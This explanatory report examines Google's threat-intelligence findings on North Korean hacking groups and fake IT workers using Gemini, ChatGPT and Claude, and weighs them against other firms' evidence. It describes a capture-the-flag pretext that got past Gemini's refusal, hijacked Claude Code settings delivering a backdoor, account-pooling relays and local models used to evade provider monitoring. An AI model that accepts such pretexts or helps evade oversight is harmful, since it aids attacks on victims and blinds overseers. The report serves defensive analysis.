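# North Korean hackers and undercover IT workers in Google's reports on the misuse of Gemini

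## Who the actors are and how Google sees what they ask Gemini

Hackers who work for the North Korean government use Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the chat assistant built on them, for much the same tasks as anyone else, such as looking things up, fixing code and drafting text. The evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google team that tracks state-backed hackers, serious cybercrime and influence campaigns. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the first of a series of reports, GTIG identified nine North Korean groups among Gemini's users. The groups researched companies and armed forces and asked for help with malicious code. At least one group also drafted cover letters and looked into salaries and vacancies. GTIG judged that this job-hunting likely supported a scheme in which North Koreans take remote IT jobs abroad under false identities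 and send their pay to the state.

Google formed GTIG from two older teams. Mandiant Intelligence was part of Mandiant, a security company Google bought in 2022 that other firms call in after a break-in. The Threat Analysis Group watched for attacks on Google and its users. GTIG can therefore draw on evidence from victims' networks as well as from accounts on Google's own services.

Analysts call a hacking team that works for a government an "advanced persistent threat", or APT, and give the well-established ones a number, as in APT45. A cluster of activity that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has not yet merged into a named group gets a UNC number, as in UNC2970. Both kinds of label refer to a set of attacks that look like the work of the same people, though GTIG may not know who those people are.

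### Fake recruiters and fake applicants

North Korean operators lie about jobs in two directions, and it is easy to mix them up.

A hacker who poses as a recruiter targets people who already have jobs, such as engineers at defence companies, and offers them a better post to get them to open a file or hand over a password. UNC2970 works this way. GTIG reported in the February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that the group has consistently impersonated corporate recruiters and gone after defence targets. This old trick was still in use in August 2026, when the Lazarus group, probably the best-known North Korean hacking group, was sending out fake job offers and doctored PDFs, according to TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google*. Its targets included defence and aerospace firms, and its copycat websites rose to the top of search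 results.

An IT worker who poses as an applicant deceives the employer to get the job itself, and the immediate aim is the wage. The worker applies under a persona, an invented or stolen identity with its own résumé and photo, and may then do the work competently for months. The term "IT worker" is becoming a little too narrow, since The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes the same fraud in other kinds of remote work.

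The fake recruiter and IT worker schemes can look almost alike in a chatbot's records. UNC2970 asked Gemini about technical roles and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies, while a group in the January 2025 report asked about average salaries and jobs on LinkedIn. GTIG interprets UNC2970's questions as preparation for posing as recruiters, and the other group's as help for the IT worker scheme. The wording of the prompts does little to justify these different interpretations, which GTIG bases on what it already knows about the users.

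### How GTIG arrives at a finding

GTIG is already tracking a group of hackers before anyone at Google looks at the group's Gemini conversations. It does so through what Google calls "a wide variety of technical signals" about the hackers and their infrastructure. Google does not list these signals, but in threat intelligence they are usually things like server addresses, domain names and malware that recur from one attack to the next.

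GTIG then matches the signals to activity on Google's own services. Suppose someone logs in to Gemini from a server that GTIG already ties to a phishing operation: the account becomes a lead. (The example is hypothetical, as the January 2025 report contains no worked case of a match.)

For the first report, GTIG combined analyst review of prompts with analysis assisted by a large language model (LLM), the same type of AI system as Gemini. Google did not disclose how many prompts a person read, how the model sorted the rest, or how often analysts and the model disagreed.

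A user's intent can be hard to judge from a prompt alone. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a hacker, linked by GTIG to China, who asked Gemini for help in attacking a system and got a safety response, in which the model declines or gives only safe general advice. The hacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking game, and Gemini gave useful help. GTIG pointed out that the same questions from a real contestant would be harmless. It therefore infers intent largely from identity, so its conclusions depend heavily on matching the account to the right group. If the match is wrong, GTIG would treat an ordinary job-seeker's question about pay as evidence of a state operation.

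Later events sometimes support the judgment. In the clearest case, Google reported that UNC6418, a group it has not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and that GTIG soon afterwards saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts. The evidence for North Korea is weaker. The January 2025 report says that some of one group's research was on organisations it had already tried to attack in campaigns Google had detected. In other cases GTIG leaves the purpose open, as when it saw APT43, another North Korean group, visit several AI tools and wrote that the reason was unclear.

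Once GTIG has decided how to interpret the activity, Google acts against the accounts. In January 2025, Google wrote only of "disrupting" the hackers' activity. By November 2025, it reported that it had disabled the accounts of two North Korean clusters, UNC1069 and UNC4899, which had both used Gemini for coding and other tasks.

In the last step, GTIG passes what it has learned to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. DeepMind uses it to strengthen Gemini's classifiers, which are filters trained to flag harmful requests or answers, and the model itself, so that it refuses similar requests in future. Google's short summary of its May 2026 findings lists the same two measures, along with disabling accounts. It is hard to tell how well any of this works, because the November 2025 report repeats nearly the same sentence about stronger classifiers for one hacking group after another but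 gives no test of how often Gemini refused such requests before and after the change.

Prompts can also help Google track the groups that write them, a source of information that outside security firms lack. An Iranian group pasted a script into Gemini that still contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and GTIG used the mistake to disrupt the wider campaign.

### The reports and where their data come from

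SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) dates the first report to 29 January 2025. A Google spokesperson cited in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* said the research took place over the course of 2024. The report's Gemini findings cover only the web application, the chat service that people open in a browser, and not the programming interface (API) through which other software calls the model. A separate panel on North Korea mentions other companies' products, including writing assistants where IT workers had accounts. For those products, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) could report the accounts but not what the workers typed.

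The second report, published on 5 November 2025, drew on what Google called the broader threat landscape, including malware samples that sent requests to AI models while running. Some requests went to Gemini's API and others to another developer's model. The report of 12 February 2026 covered the last quarter of 2025. In it, GTIG wrote that it had begun to see direct and indirect links between Gemini prompts and real-world attacks, and the UNC6418 case is one of these links.

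The 11 May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* widened the evidence base again, listing three sources: Mandiant's incident response work (the investigation of break-ins at client organisations), Gemini, and GTIG's own research. The two most recent editions, dated 8 September and 16 November 2026, have the widest scope, covering the misuse of "Gemini and other non-Google tools".

The tone of Google's reports has changed along with the data. In January 2025 GTIG thought AI useful to hackers but "not yet the game-changer" that some claimed it was, and found no novel capabilities. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarises the September edition as describing criminals and state hackers who increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. The November edition is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses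 a Significant Threshold*, where "agentic" refers to AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists some of the ways Google says Chinese and North Korean hackers now use AI: to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

Because recent editions draw on a wider base of evidence, a North Korean finding in them may have nothing to do with Gemini. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes the main North Korean case of November 2026, in which a suspected North Korean cluster called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and abused the victims' own AI coding assistants. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic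 Claude Code*, the assistant was Claude Code, made by Google's competitor Anthropic, and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is a newer name for UNC1069, whose Gemini account Google had disabled a year before. Evidence from intrusions can show what hackers did with AI during an attack, which prompts alone cannot, but it doesn't show what they ask Gemini.

The May 2026 edition also describes AI use that may not have involved Gemini. GTIG was confident that an AI model had helped criminals write an attack script, partly because the script contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations, but it did not believe the model was Gemini. The edition also reports that APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts about software flaws, but it does not name the model that received them.

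### What Google cannot see, and what others can check

Because GTIG starts from groups it already tracks, it will tend to miss North Koreans who open new accounts over clean connections and have no tie to a known attack. They look like any other user. This probably matters more for IT workers than for hackers, since IT workers' jobs depend on passing for ordinary applicants located elsewhere. Hackers can also make their accounts harder to trace. Google described services that pool many AI accounts and relay requests through them, which mixes each user's traffic with that of others, though the groups it named as users of these services were Chinese. Google said AI providers can look for traces of the services in network data. This should help somewhat, but Google gave no figure for how much misuse it catches.

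GTIG also cannot see what North Korean groups ask other companies' models, though it may learn that a group has an account, as it did with the writing assistants. If hackers run a model on their own machines, no provider can see their prompts. In January 2025 GTIG raised this possibility to explain why Russian groups used Gemini so little. It did not raise it for North Korean groups, but they could do the same. iTnews' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools* reported in August 2026 that one group was building its own tools for attacking targets and gathering information about them beforehand.

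The reports also don't establish how common any use is. In January 2025 Google gave the number of North Korean groups, nine, but not the number of prompts or accounts, so the cover letters could come from one busy week or from a year of steady work. It gave slightly more detail about Iran, where a single group accounted for over 30% of the use by state-backed hackers. It also wrote that Iran and China produced the highest volume overall, which puts North Korea below them by an unpublished margin. The figure for APT45, thousands of prompts, is rough and covers one group's work on one task, so it doesn't show what share of North Korean activity involves job applications.

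Google is also reporting on its own product. It has an interest in showing that Gemini's safeguards hold and that the threat is serious, because it sells protection against that threat. On the day of the November 2026 edition, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents a defence product that runs on Gemini alongside the shift to autonomous attacks. Still, Google does publish things that reflect poorly on it. In January 2025 it stated that Gemini had produced nothing that hackers could plausibly use in a successful campaign. Ten months later it published the capture-the-flag case, in which a simple pretext got past Gemini's safeguards.

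Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts, the full prompts or Gemini's replies, or check how Google matched an account to a hacking group, and Google chooses which examples to print. They can, however, compare the reports with evidence that Google does not control. One source is Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), although Microsoft, like Google, sells security products. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found over 100 files meant to lure victims, with dozens created at a time within minutes, and inferred from the pace that an AI platform had very likely written them. On the fake applicants, Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell of IT workers who used AI in job interviews. Both cases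 make it more believable that North Koreans use AI in the ways GTIG describes, but neither can confirm what a particular group typed into Gemini, for which Google's reports are the only source.

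## Researching targets and supporting attacks with Gemini

### What GTIG found in January 2025

The nine North Korean groups in Google's first report used Gemini largely as a reference tool. Google listed most of their questions without saying which group asked them, so the list describes North Korean hackers as a whole. They looked up companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, the US and South Korean militaries, and German defence organisations. They also asked about cryptocurrency, the networks that run industrial plants, famous past cyberattacks, and the cyber forces of foreign militaries. Some asked more practical questions, such as which providers host websites for free, since hackers need somewhere to put phishing pages and the servers that control their malware.

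In one case GTIG had more evidence than the fact that these are typical North Korean targets. A group asked about organisations across many industries and regions, including some that it had also tried to attack with phishing emails and malware. The overlap makes it much more likely that the questions were reconnaissance, but it doesn't show which came first. The group may have looked up a company before attacking it, or returned to it after Google blocked the first attempt. GTIG gave no dates and did not trace any detail from a Gemini answer to a phishing message.

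The most alarming questions were about the locations, news coverage and security of South Korea's nuclear power plants. Gemini answered with public facts that were easy to find with a search engine, and its translation would have added little for a Korean speaker. GTIG listed nuclear technology among the topics of strategic interest to the North Korean government, so the questions may have served general intelligence work as much as any plan to attack a plant.

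The groups also asked Gemini for code, with mixed results. One wanted a program to record from a webcam. Gemini supplied several versions, but the group kept asking, which GTIG took as a possible sign of frustration. GTIG also saw a group ask for code to detect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to study malware safely. Gemini provided snippets that make simple checks. The groups also requested code to target Google's own products, such as scripts to steal data from compromised Gmail accounts.

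GTIG was discussing attempts to abuse Google's products when it said Gemini produced nothing of plausible use in a successful campaign. That statement fits the other coding requests less well. Some malware does contain a small virtual-machine check, but a competent programmer could write one without help, so the snippets probably saved the hackers some time and gave them no new ability. GTIG compared generative AI used by skilled people to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that both security testers and criminals use.

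### Four groups, from November 2025 to May 2026

Later reports linked specific requests to specific groups, which makes it easier to trace a case from request to outcome, though usually at least one step is still missing.

**UNC1069** steals cryptocurrency, mostly by deceiving people. Google reported in November 2025 that the group had asked Gemini about cryptocurrency concepts and about where wallet applications store their users' data. It also used Gemini to generate lures and Spanish-language messages that made work-related excuses or asked to reschedule meetings. Such messages help a hacker keep deceiving someone in a language the hacker barely speaks, and GTIG saw them as a way for the group to reach more victims.

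UNC1069 then tried to develop code for stealing cryptocurrency, along with fake software-update instructions to trick people into giving up their login details. GTIG called this an attempt and did not report Gemini's replies, so Gemini may have refused or helped in part.

GTIG had also recently seen UNC1069 use deepfake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to spread a backdoor, a program that gives hackers continuing access to a computer. The hackers disguised the download as a Zoom component. GTIG described this campaign as separate from the group's use of Gemini and did not name the tool used to make the deepfakes.

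**UNC4899** is notable for supply-chain attacks, in which hackers compromise a supplier to get at its customers. It used Gemini to develop code, improve its tools and research exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws). GTIG inferred from the research topics that the group was likely preparing to attack web browsers and "edge devices", such as the routers that connect a company's network to the internet. GTIG did not report Gemini's answers or any attack that used the research, so the finding is evidence of the group's aims but provides little evidence of what it achieved.

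Google's February 2026 report describes how **UNC2970**, a group that poses as recruiters, asked Gemini about companies, technical roles and pay. Morris, in *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups*, adds that the group used Gemini to combine public information into detailed profiles of people who work in defence and cybersecurity. The profiles supported Operation Dream Job, a long-running campaign built on fake job offers.

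A fake job offer works best when the title, salary and speciality all suit the person who receives it. Someone can work these out by hand for one engineer, but Gemini saves more time as the list of targets grows. It is fairly clear that Gemini collated and summarised public material, but harder to judge how this affected the campaign. Morris associates UNC2970 with Lazarus, which was still sending out fake job offers in August 2026. However, the group used this method long before it had Gemini, and the later offers don't show that the profiles made a difference.

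**APT45** sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities, according to Google's May 2026 report. Known vulnerabilities are software flaws that are already public and usually have a fix. They remain useful to hackers because many organisations are slow to install the fix. The number of near-identical prompts suggests that a script sent them, though this is an inference.

GTIG did not name the model, which may not have been Gemini. The prompts alone don't show how many of the analyses were correct or whether APT45 used any of them in an attack. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that GTIG saw significant interest among Chinese and North Korean hackers in using AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

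### The intrusions of November 2026

The North Korean case in Google's November 2026 report is MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's intrusions at cryptocurrency companies. GTIG could describe how the attack unfolded but, judging by the published accounts, not what the hackers typed into any chatbot.

Cornelißen's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) describes how the attack began with fake recruiters on job sites. They invited employees of cryptocurrency companies to a fake meeting page with instructions to run a "diagnostic" script to fix a problem with the call. The script launched further code, which GTIG judged a large language model had likely written, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026). The hackers then got into the companies' internal code and changed the AI coding assistant's settings so that it downloaded a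 backdoor when an employee started it.

AI also made the recruiters' photos. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) reports that the images carried SynthID watermarks, hidden marks that Google DeepMind developed to identify AI-generated content. Google's image generators add these marks, so the photos may have come from Gemini or another Google product, but other developers have also adopted SynthID.

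The outcome is clearer than in the earlier cases because the hackers got into several organisations. But CoinLab notes that the public account doesn't name the companies or show that any money was stolen, and that GTIG calls the group behind the attack only a "suspected" MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE cluster.

If Bureau of AI is right that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is a newer name for UNC1069, then a year after Google disabled its Gemini account, the group was still using fake technical instructions to deceive people in the same industry, and it still had help from AI. Losing the account may have slowed the group down, but it could turn to other models.

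### AI tools outside Google's view

Some North Korean groups were using other companies' AI from the start. In January 2025 Google reported that APT43, which other security firms call Kimsuky, had opened several public chatbots and image generators, including some that could alter pictures or create realistic portraits. The group had also referred to chatbots alongside a Korean phrase meaning "North Korean nuclear issue solution". GTIG took this as a sign that APT43 used AI for technical research and to analyse public material on South Korean foreign and military affairs. If so, some of its AI use was ordinary intelligence work that involved no hacking.

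GTIG could only suggest possible uses for the rest, based on the tools' capabilities and APT43's past behaviour: emails that build rapport with a target, lures and malicious scripts. For UNC1069, however, it could report that the excuses were in Spanish.

Press reports in August 2026 said that Kimsuky was running AI on its own machines. No provider receives the prompts sent to a local model, so no company can refuse a request, disable an account or use what it learns to improve its filters. Hackers can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing. GTIG can't use its usual method of matching accounts to known groups, because there is no account.

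Investigators would then have to rely on traces of AI in the attack, such as a watermark in a photo or the style of a script. Both kinds appeared in the MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE case. These traces can suggest that hackers used AI, but they rarely show which model they used or what they asked it for, and a careful group can remove some of them.

Running a model locally takes suitable hardware, and the models that anyone can download tend to be weaker than the best hosted ones. Groups may therefore keep using services like Gemini for hard problems and do routine or sensitive work on local models. Microsoft found in October 2026 that North Korean hackers were adopting AI to varying degrees, so there is no reason to expect them all to switch at once. But because some might, any future fall in North Korean use of Gemini will be hard to interpret. It could mean that Google's safeguards were working or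 that the hackers had switched to other models.

### GTIG's changing verdict and the North Korean cases

GTIG takes AI's usefulness to attackers more seriously than it did in January 2025. But its reports cover hackers of every kind, and the North Korean cases only partly support this change in view.

GTIG's January 2025 findings on North Korea fit its conclusion at the time that Gemini made threat actors more productive but didn't give them novel capabilities. The North Korean groups had obtained little more from Gemini than public facts, drafts and short pieces of code.

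In November 2025 Google announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers no longer used AI only for productivity but also deployed malware that calls an AI model while it runs. GTIG didn't attribute any of this malware to North Korea. It listed five malicious programs with novel AI features and named a state-backed user for only one, the Russian group APT28. In the same report, GTIG classed UNC1069's use of Gemini as productivity, similar to what it had found in January. It placed UNC4899 under a heading about attempts to develop novel capabilities, but this may reflect the group's aims more than any new way of using AI, because in January GTIG had counted Iranian groups' use of Gemini to research vulnerabilities and exploits as productivity.

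The February 2026 report was more restrained. GTIG had not seen state-backed hackers achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally change the threat, according to *The Offline Turn*, an August 2026 blog post by cyberwarrior76. UNC2970's profiles are consistent with that, since a patient person could do the same kind of research with a search engine.

APT45 is the best North Korean evidence of a real change. In May 2026 Google described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, and the group's thousands of prompts on a single task are a fair example. A skilled hacker might be able to do any one of the analyses alone, but thousands of them would occupy a team for a long time. Whether this is a new capability depends partly on the definition. Although no single step is new, a group that could work through the list of known flaws in days would matter a good deal to a company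 that takes two months to install a fix. How much depends on the quality of the analyses, which can't be judged from the number of prompts.

The best-known case in the September 2026 report, a large theft of login details, has no reported link to North Korea. The attacker, whom CyberInsider describes as financially motivated, used a team of AI agents to build and launch the operation in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, as saying that all threat actors can now be assumed to use AI and to have benefited from it. That presumably includes the North Korean groups, but it is an assumption and adds no evidence of how much they have gained.

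The "threshold" in the title of the November 2026 report refers to a different case, an AI framework that GTIG found on an exposed server, set up to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement. Cornelißen notes that its configuration contained comments in Russian and that GTIG has not attributed it to any group. Accounts differ on whether it had attacked anyone. Cornelißen writes that its targets were mainly French media and education websites, and Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, also describes it as exploiting flaws. EconoTimes reports that GTIG was describing what the framework was configured to do and had not verified that this copy did it. EconoTimes' narrower account is safer to rely on, but neither account is evidence about North Korea.

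MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's attacks, described in the same report, did not cross that threshold. They depended on persuading people to run a script, and CoinLab cautions against conflating them with the automated framework to suggest that an autonomous system steals cryptocurrency. The attacks were new in using the victims' coding assistant to deliver malware. According to Cornelißen, this required no flaw in the assistant, which is designed to follow settings that a team shares. The hackers exploited the access to code that companies now give AI tools, and they could have done so without being any better at using AI themselves.

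Judging by the North Korean cases alone, "productivity gains" remained a fair description until early 2026, and APT45's prompts are a reason to think the gains have since become large. The evidence for autonomous attacks comes from cases involving other hackers. North Korean groups could be running similar systems where Google can't see them, and the reports about Kimsuky make that more plausible, but running a model on their own machines is still far from carrying out an autonomous attack.

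## Using Gemini to apply for jobs under false identities

In its January 2025 report, Google listed six uses of Gemini that it connected with North Korea's IT worker scheme. None involves hacking, and any one of them could come from an ordinary person looking for remote work. Google wrote that the scheme involves thousands of North Koreans and has affected hundreds of companies in the United States, so even modest help with applications could have a large combined effect.

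### From finding a vacancy to writing the letter

GTIG listed the six uses but did not follow any single application from start to finish. Together, they cover much of the work a job-seeker does before an interview.

Some of the questions to Gemini were about finding work. They covered the best Discord servers for freelancers, which are group chats where people swap leads and advice, as well as jobs on LinkedIn and average salaries for specific jobs. Salary figures would help anyone negotiate, but they would also help an impostor ask for a plausible amount, since an applicant who claims to live in California but asks for a third of the local rate may arouse suspicion.

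Gemini generated cover letters from job postings. Presumably the user pasted in an advertisement and got back a letter that addressed its requirements. Writing such a letter can take a person half an hour, or longer in a foreign language, but a chatbot takes a minute or so, which lets the same persona apply for many more jobs. Freelancers use work proposals in a similar way, as short pitches for projects that clients post. Both kinds of document fit GTIG's description of the scheme as seeking freelance and full-time work.

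GTIG doesn't explain the last item, which it lists as "exchange with overseas employees". Elsewhere it mentions questions about "overseas employee exchanges". These phrases could refer to programmes that send staff abroad or to ways of contacting people who already work there.

GTIG's January 2025 report does not list writing résumés among the ways North Koreans used Gemini. GTIG found résumés for invented personas in Google's separate work on a suspected facilitator, a person outside North Korea who helps IT workers get and keep their jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported that suspected North Korean IT workers used AI to write résumés.

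Most of the details are about one group, which GTIG did not name. This group drafted the cover letters and proposals, researched salaries, and asked about LinkedIn jobs and employee exchanges. GTIG does not mention the Discord question in its description of the group, so someone else may have asked it. The report gives no evidence that job-hunting was common among the other North Korean groups.

GTIG also saw North Korean users ask how to get around restrictions on Google Voice, a service that provides US phone numbers. It classified this as an attempt to abuse Google's products and did not connect it with the IT workers. The request may have been related to job applications, since a US number would help someone pose as an American applicant, but it would also be useful for phishing.

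GTIG did not report whether anyone sent the letters or got a job with them. Google's later reports, from November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, contain no new findings on job applications. Google did the research in 2024, though some press accounts from 2026 present the cover letters as a new discovery. The lack of new findings doesn't show that the practice stopped, since the workers may have moved out of GTIG's view, or GTIG may have seen more of the same and not thought it worth reporting.

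### Who asked, and what they asked

GTIG acknowledges that employment research "would be typical for any job seeker" and calls the connection to the scheme "likely". It states as fact that the users belonged to North Korean groups, and hedges only about why they were researching jobs.

A group that poses as recruiters might also study vacancies and pay, as UNC2970 later did, but a fake recruiter has little reason to write cover letters. Hackers might instead apply for a job mainly to get inside a particular company and steal from it. The published prompts don't rule this out, although a North Korean who takes a job under a false name could both earn a salary and steal, and GTIG would probably count it as part of the scheme either way.

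An invented example shows why GTIG could not have started from the text of the requests. Suppose that 1,000,000 people ask a chatbot for a cover letter and that 100 of them are North Korean IT workers. A filter catches 90% of the IT workers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 IT workers and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest applicants, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. For even half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest applicant in 11,000.

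The example favors the filter by assuming that IT workers' requests differ from other people's. A request to turn a job posting into a cover letter may look exactly the same whoever sends it, and then the filter would do no better than picking people at random.

The numbers change if an investigator starts from the accounts. Suppose server addresses and other technical evidence have already narrowed the million people to 200, half of them IT workers. The same filter would then catch 90 of the 100 IT workers and wrongly flag one of the other 100 people. GTIG's method resembles this, though nobody outside Google knows how accurate its starting pool is.

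Account evidence can identify hackers even before they type anything. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes such a case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). North Korean hackers who ran a fake-recruiter campaign created four accounts on 22 October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that other investigators had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts before the hackers typed any prompts, and the hackers abandoned the other two.

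Microsoft used similar evidence to find the applications themselves. It saw computers that it already associated with Jasper Sleet, its name for the fake IT worker operation, connect to Workday, software that many companies use for hiring. The computers retrieved job postings and submitted applications and questionnaires. This fills a gap in GTIG's account by showing that North Korean applications reached employers' systems, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote them.

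Investigators can learn more from text when they can read a long series of requests from the same user. OpenAI explains in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks for patterns of behaviour so that it can stop malicious users without disrupting everyone else. Investigators can learn almost nothing from a cover letter alone, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when the same user then asks for an invented referee and an excuse for never appearing on video.

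### Writing aids, AI training work and an altered photo

GTIG wrote in its first report that IT workers had accounts on the writing assistants Monica and Ahrefs, which it thought could help people who were not fluent in their employers' language. Without the workers' text, these accounts are weaker evidence of how IT workers use AI than the Gemini prompts are. They are better evidence of who was using it, because GTIG identified the account holders as IT workers but the Gemini users only as members of state-backed groups.

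The workers also kept accounts at Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models. People in such jobs typically write or grade example answers. GTIG didn't say why the workers had these accounts or whether they earned anything from them. The simplest explanation is that they wanted another source of remote income, and this work usually involves little contact with colleagues. Nothing in the report suggests they were trying to tamper with the models.

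GTIG also noticed that a suspected IT worker's profile photo closely resembled several different pictures on the internet. It concluded that someone had probably made the photo with a manipulation tool. The tool may not have used AI, since ordinary photo-editing software can also combine faces.

Later evidence on images is firmer. Microsoft wrote about the IT workers again in March 2026, in *AI as tradecraft* (2026). According to TechBriefly's *AI lowering barriers for large-scale cyberattacks, Microsoft says* (2026), Microsoft observed Jasper Sleet using the Faceswap application to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished headshots for résumés. The group also used AI to list names that suited a persona's supposed background, and it tailored the résumés, a kind of document missing from GTIG's Gemini list, to specific postings.

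### What suspected IT workers asked ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took nearly the opposite approach to GTIG by starting with how accounts behaved. In February 2025, it reported in *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) that it had banned dozens of accounts because their behaviour matched what Microsoft and Google had published about the IT worker scheme. It could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. Because OpenAI used Google's description to help recognise the scheme, its findings are not a fully independent check on Google's.

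The users generated résumés, online profiles and cover letters, often tailored to one vacancy. Many honest applicants also ask a chatbot to improve a résumé, but these users invented further personas to act as their referees. They also wrote social media posts to find real people who would lend their identities for background checks or keep a company laptop at home.

OpenAI also found that the personas seemed to use its models during interviews to answer technical and behavioural questions. It did not see them use its speech tools, so they were probably reading text from a screen. Some users later used the models to write code, fix errors and draft messages to colleagues. Others asked for cover stories for avoiding video calls or working at odd hours. OpenAI wrote that these users appeared to have found work by then, which is a reasonable inference because people rarely need such excuses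 unless they have a job. But this doesn't show that the interview answers got them hired. OpenAI said it could see only a small part of the activity and did not estimate how many jobs the users had won.

By June 2025, the users had begun to automate their job applications. OpenAI's second case study, also called *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), describes attempts to produce résumés in bulk by combining job descriptions with skill templates and persona profiles. The users also wanted to build software to track their applications, which suggests that they were sending too many to manage by hand.

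OpenAI thought that core operators ran the automation and wrote advertisements to recruit contractors. The likely contractors, some of them apparently in Africa, filled in applications and used ChatGPT to write messages asking about their pay. If OpenAI is right, some of the people who request cover letters for the scheme are not North Korean. GTIG's method would tend to miss them, since a newly hired contractor in another country may have no link to a known group. OpenAI again said that it could not independently assess whether the operations had succeeded.

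Anthropic has the most detailed figures on what such users do all day. It started with accounts that public reporting and private tips from partners had helped it find, and then broke down how their owners used Claude in its August 2025 report:

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible part of websites and apps | 61% |
| Scripting and general programming | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
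| Building the server side of websites and apps | 3% |

Anthropic judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with active employment, whereas GTIG's list ends with applying for jobs. Anthropic's figure suggests that once people have jobs, they use AI much more for doing the work than for finding the next job, but some of the programming could be practice, tests set by employers or one-off freelance projects. Anthropic didn't publish the number of accounts or prompts. It also described users who tailored résumés and wrote cover letters, but its breakdown has no category for either, so it doesn't show how much effort went into applications.

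Anthropic published simulated prompts to illustrate what it saw. In one, the user asks which country a name comes from and then for an example of an Australian phone number. In another, the user asks what a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic means. Others are very basic technical questions, such as how to check that a programming language is installed.

Anthropic concluded from requests like these that the workers could not write code or communicate professionally without AI. This would be an important change, because North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic argues that AI has removed that limit.

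The most basic questions the workers asked Claude suggest that some of them knew very little, but they don't show that all of them did. Anthropic sees the questions people ask and not the work they manage without help, so its records make almost any user look more dependent than they are. Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI* quotes the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted 320 cases in a year, as finding AI especially important to these workers because they aren't fluent in English and probably hold three or four jobs at once. Even a competent programmer with four employers would have plenty of reasons to hand work to Claude.

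Anthropic (2025) announced that it had discovered North Koreans using Claude to get and keep jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies, but its full report attributes the Fortune 500 jobs to public reporting. Anthropic's own data are good evidence that many of the users were doing paid technical work and that Claude helped them keep it, but much weaker evidence that Claude got them the jobs.

### Evidence from interviews and employers

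Companies that run chatbots seldom learn what happened to a job application. Investigators who deal with employers, or pose as one, are more likely to find out.

In October 2026 Microsoft rated North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft put Jasper Sleet in the top stage, "operationalized", which means that the group uses AI throughout its work. Jasper Sleet used AI for résumés, interview answers and personas, and to keep the details of several fake workers consistent. Microsoft added that people still direct the operations.

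The rating measures how thoroughly the group has adopted AI, so a group could reach the top stage even if employers rejected most of its applicants. Microsoft's March findings include a little more information about results, describing AI-written messages that helped workers keep their jobs and software that disguised their accents in video interviews. Microsoft also described large-scale misuse of legitimate access, so at least some of the workers were inside companies. It is unknown how many would have got in without AI.

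In the most vivid case, which Mascellino reported in June 2026, Nisos infiltrated a cell of IT workers. It began in June 2025, when a supposed AI architect from Florida applied to Nisos for a remote job. The résumé copied the job posting almost word for word and listed tools that had not existed when the applicant claimed to have used them. The applicant's email address was brand new, and several conflicting résumés were in circulation.

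During the interviews the candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. The interviewers then made up a hurricane and asked how it had affected the candidate's supposed home in Florida. The candidate reported some light rain and wind. This was good evidence that the candidate didn't live in Florida, but it wasn't good evidence that a chatbot had written the answer, since a nervous person could easily have bluffed.

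The application succeeded in the sense that Nisos sent the candidate a laptop, but AI does not deserve credit for that, because the firm was already suspicious and was playing along. The tailored résumé and the apparent reading had helped give the candidate away. Nisos's later look inside the cell is more relevant, because it revealed several personas working for different companies at the same time. Those employers had presumably been fooled, but Nisos could not observe their interviews, so AI's role in them is a guess.

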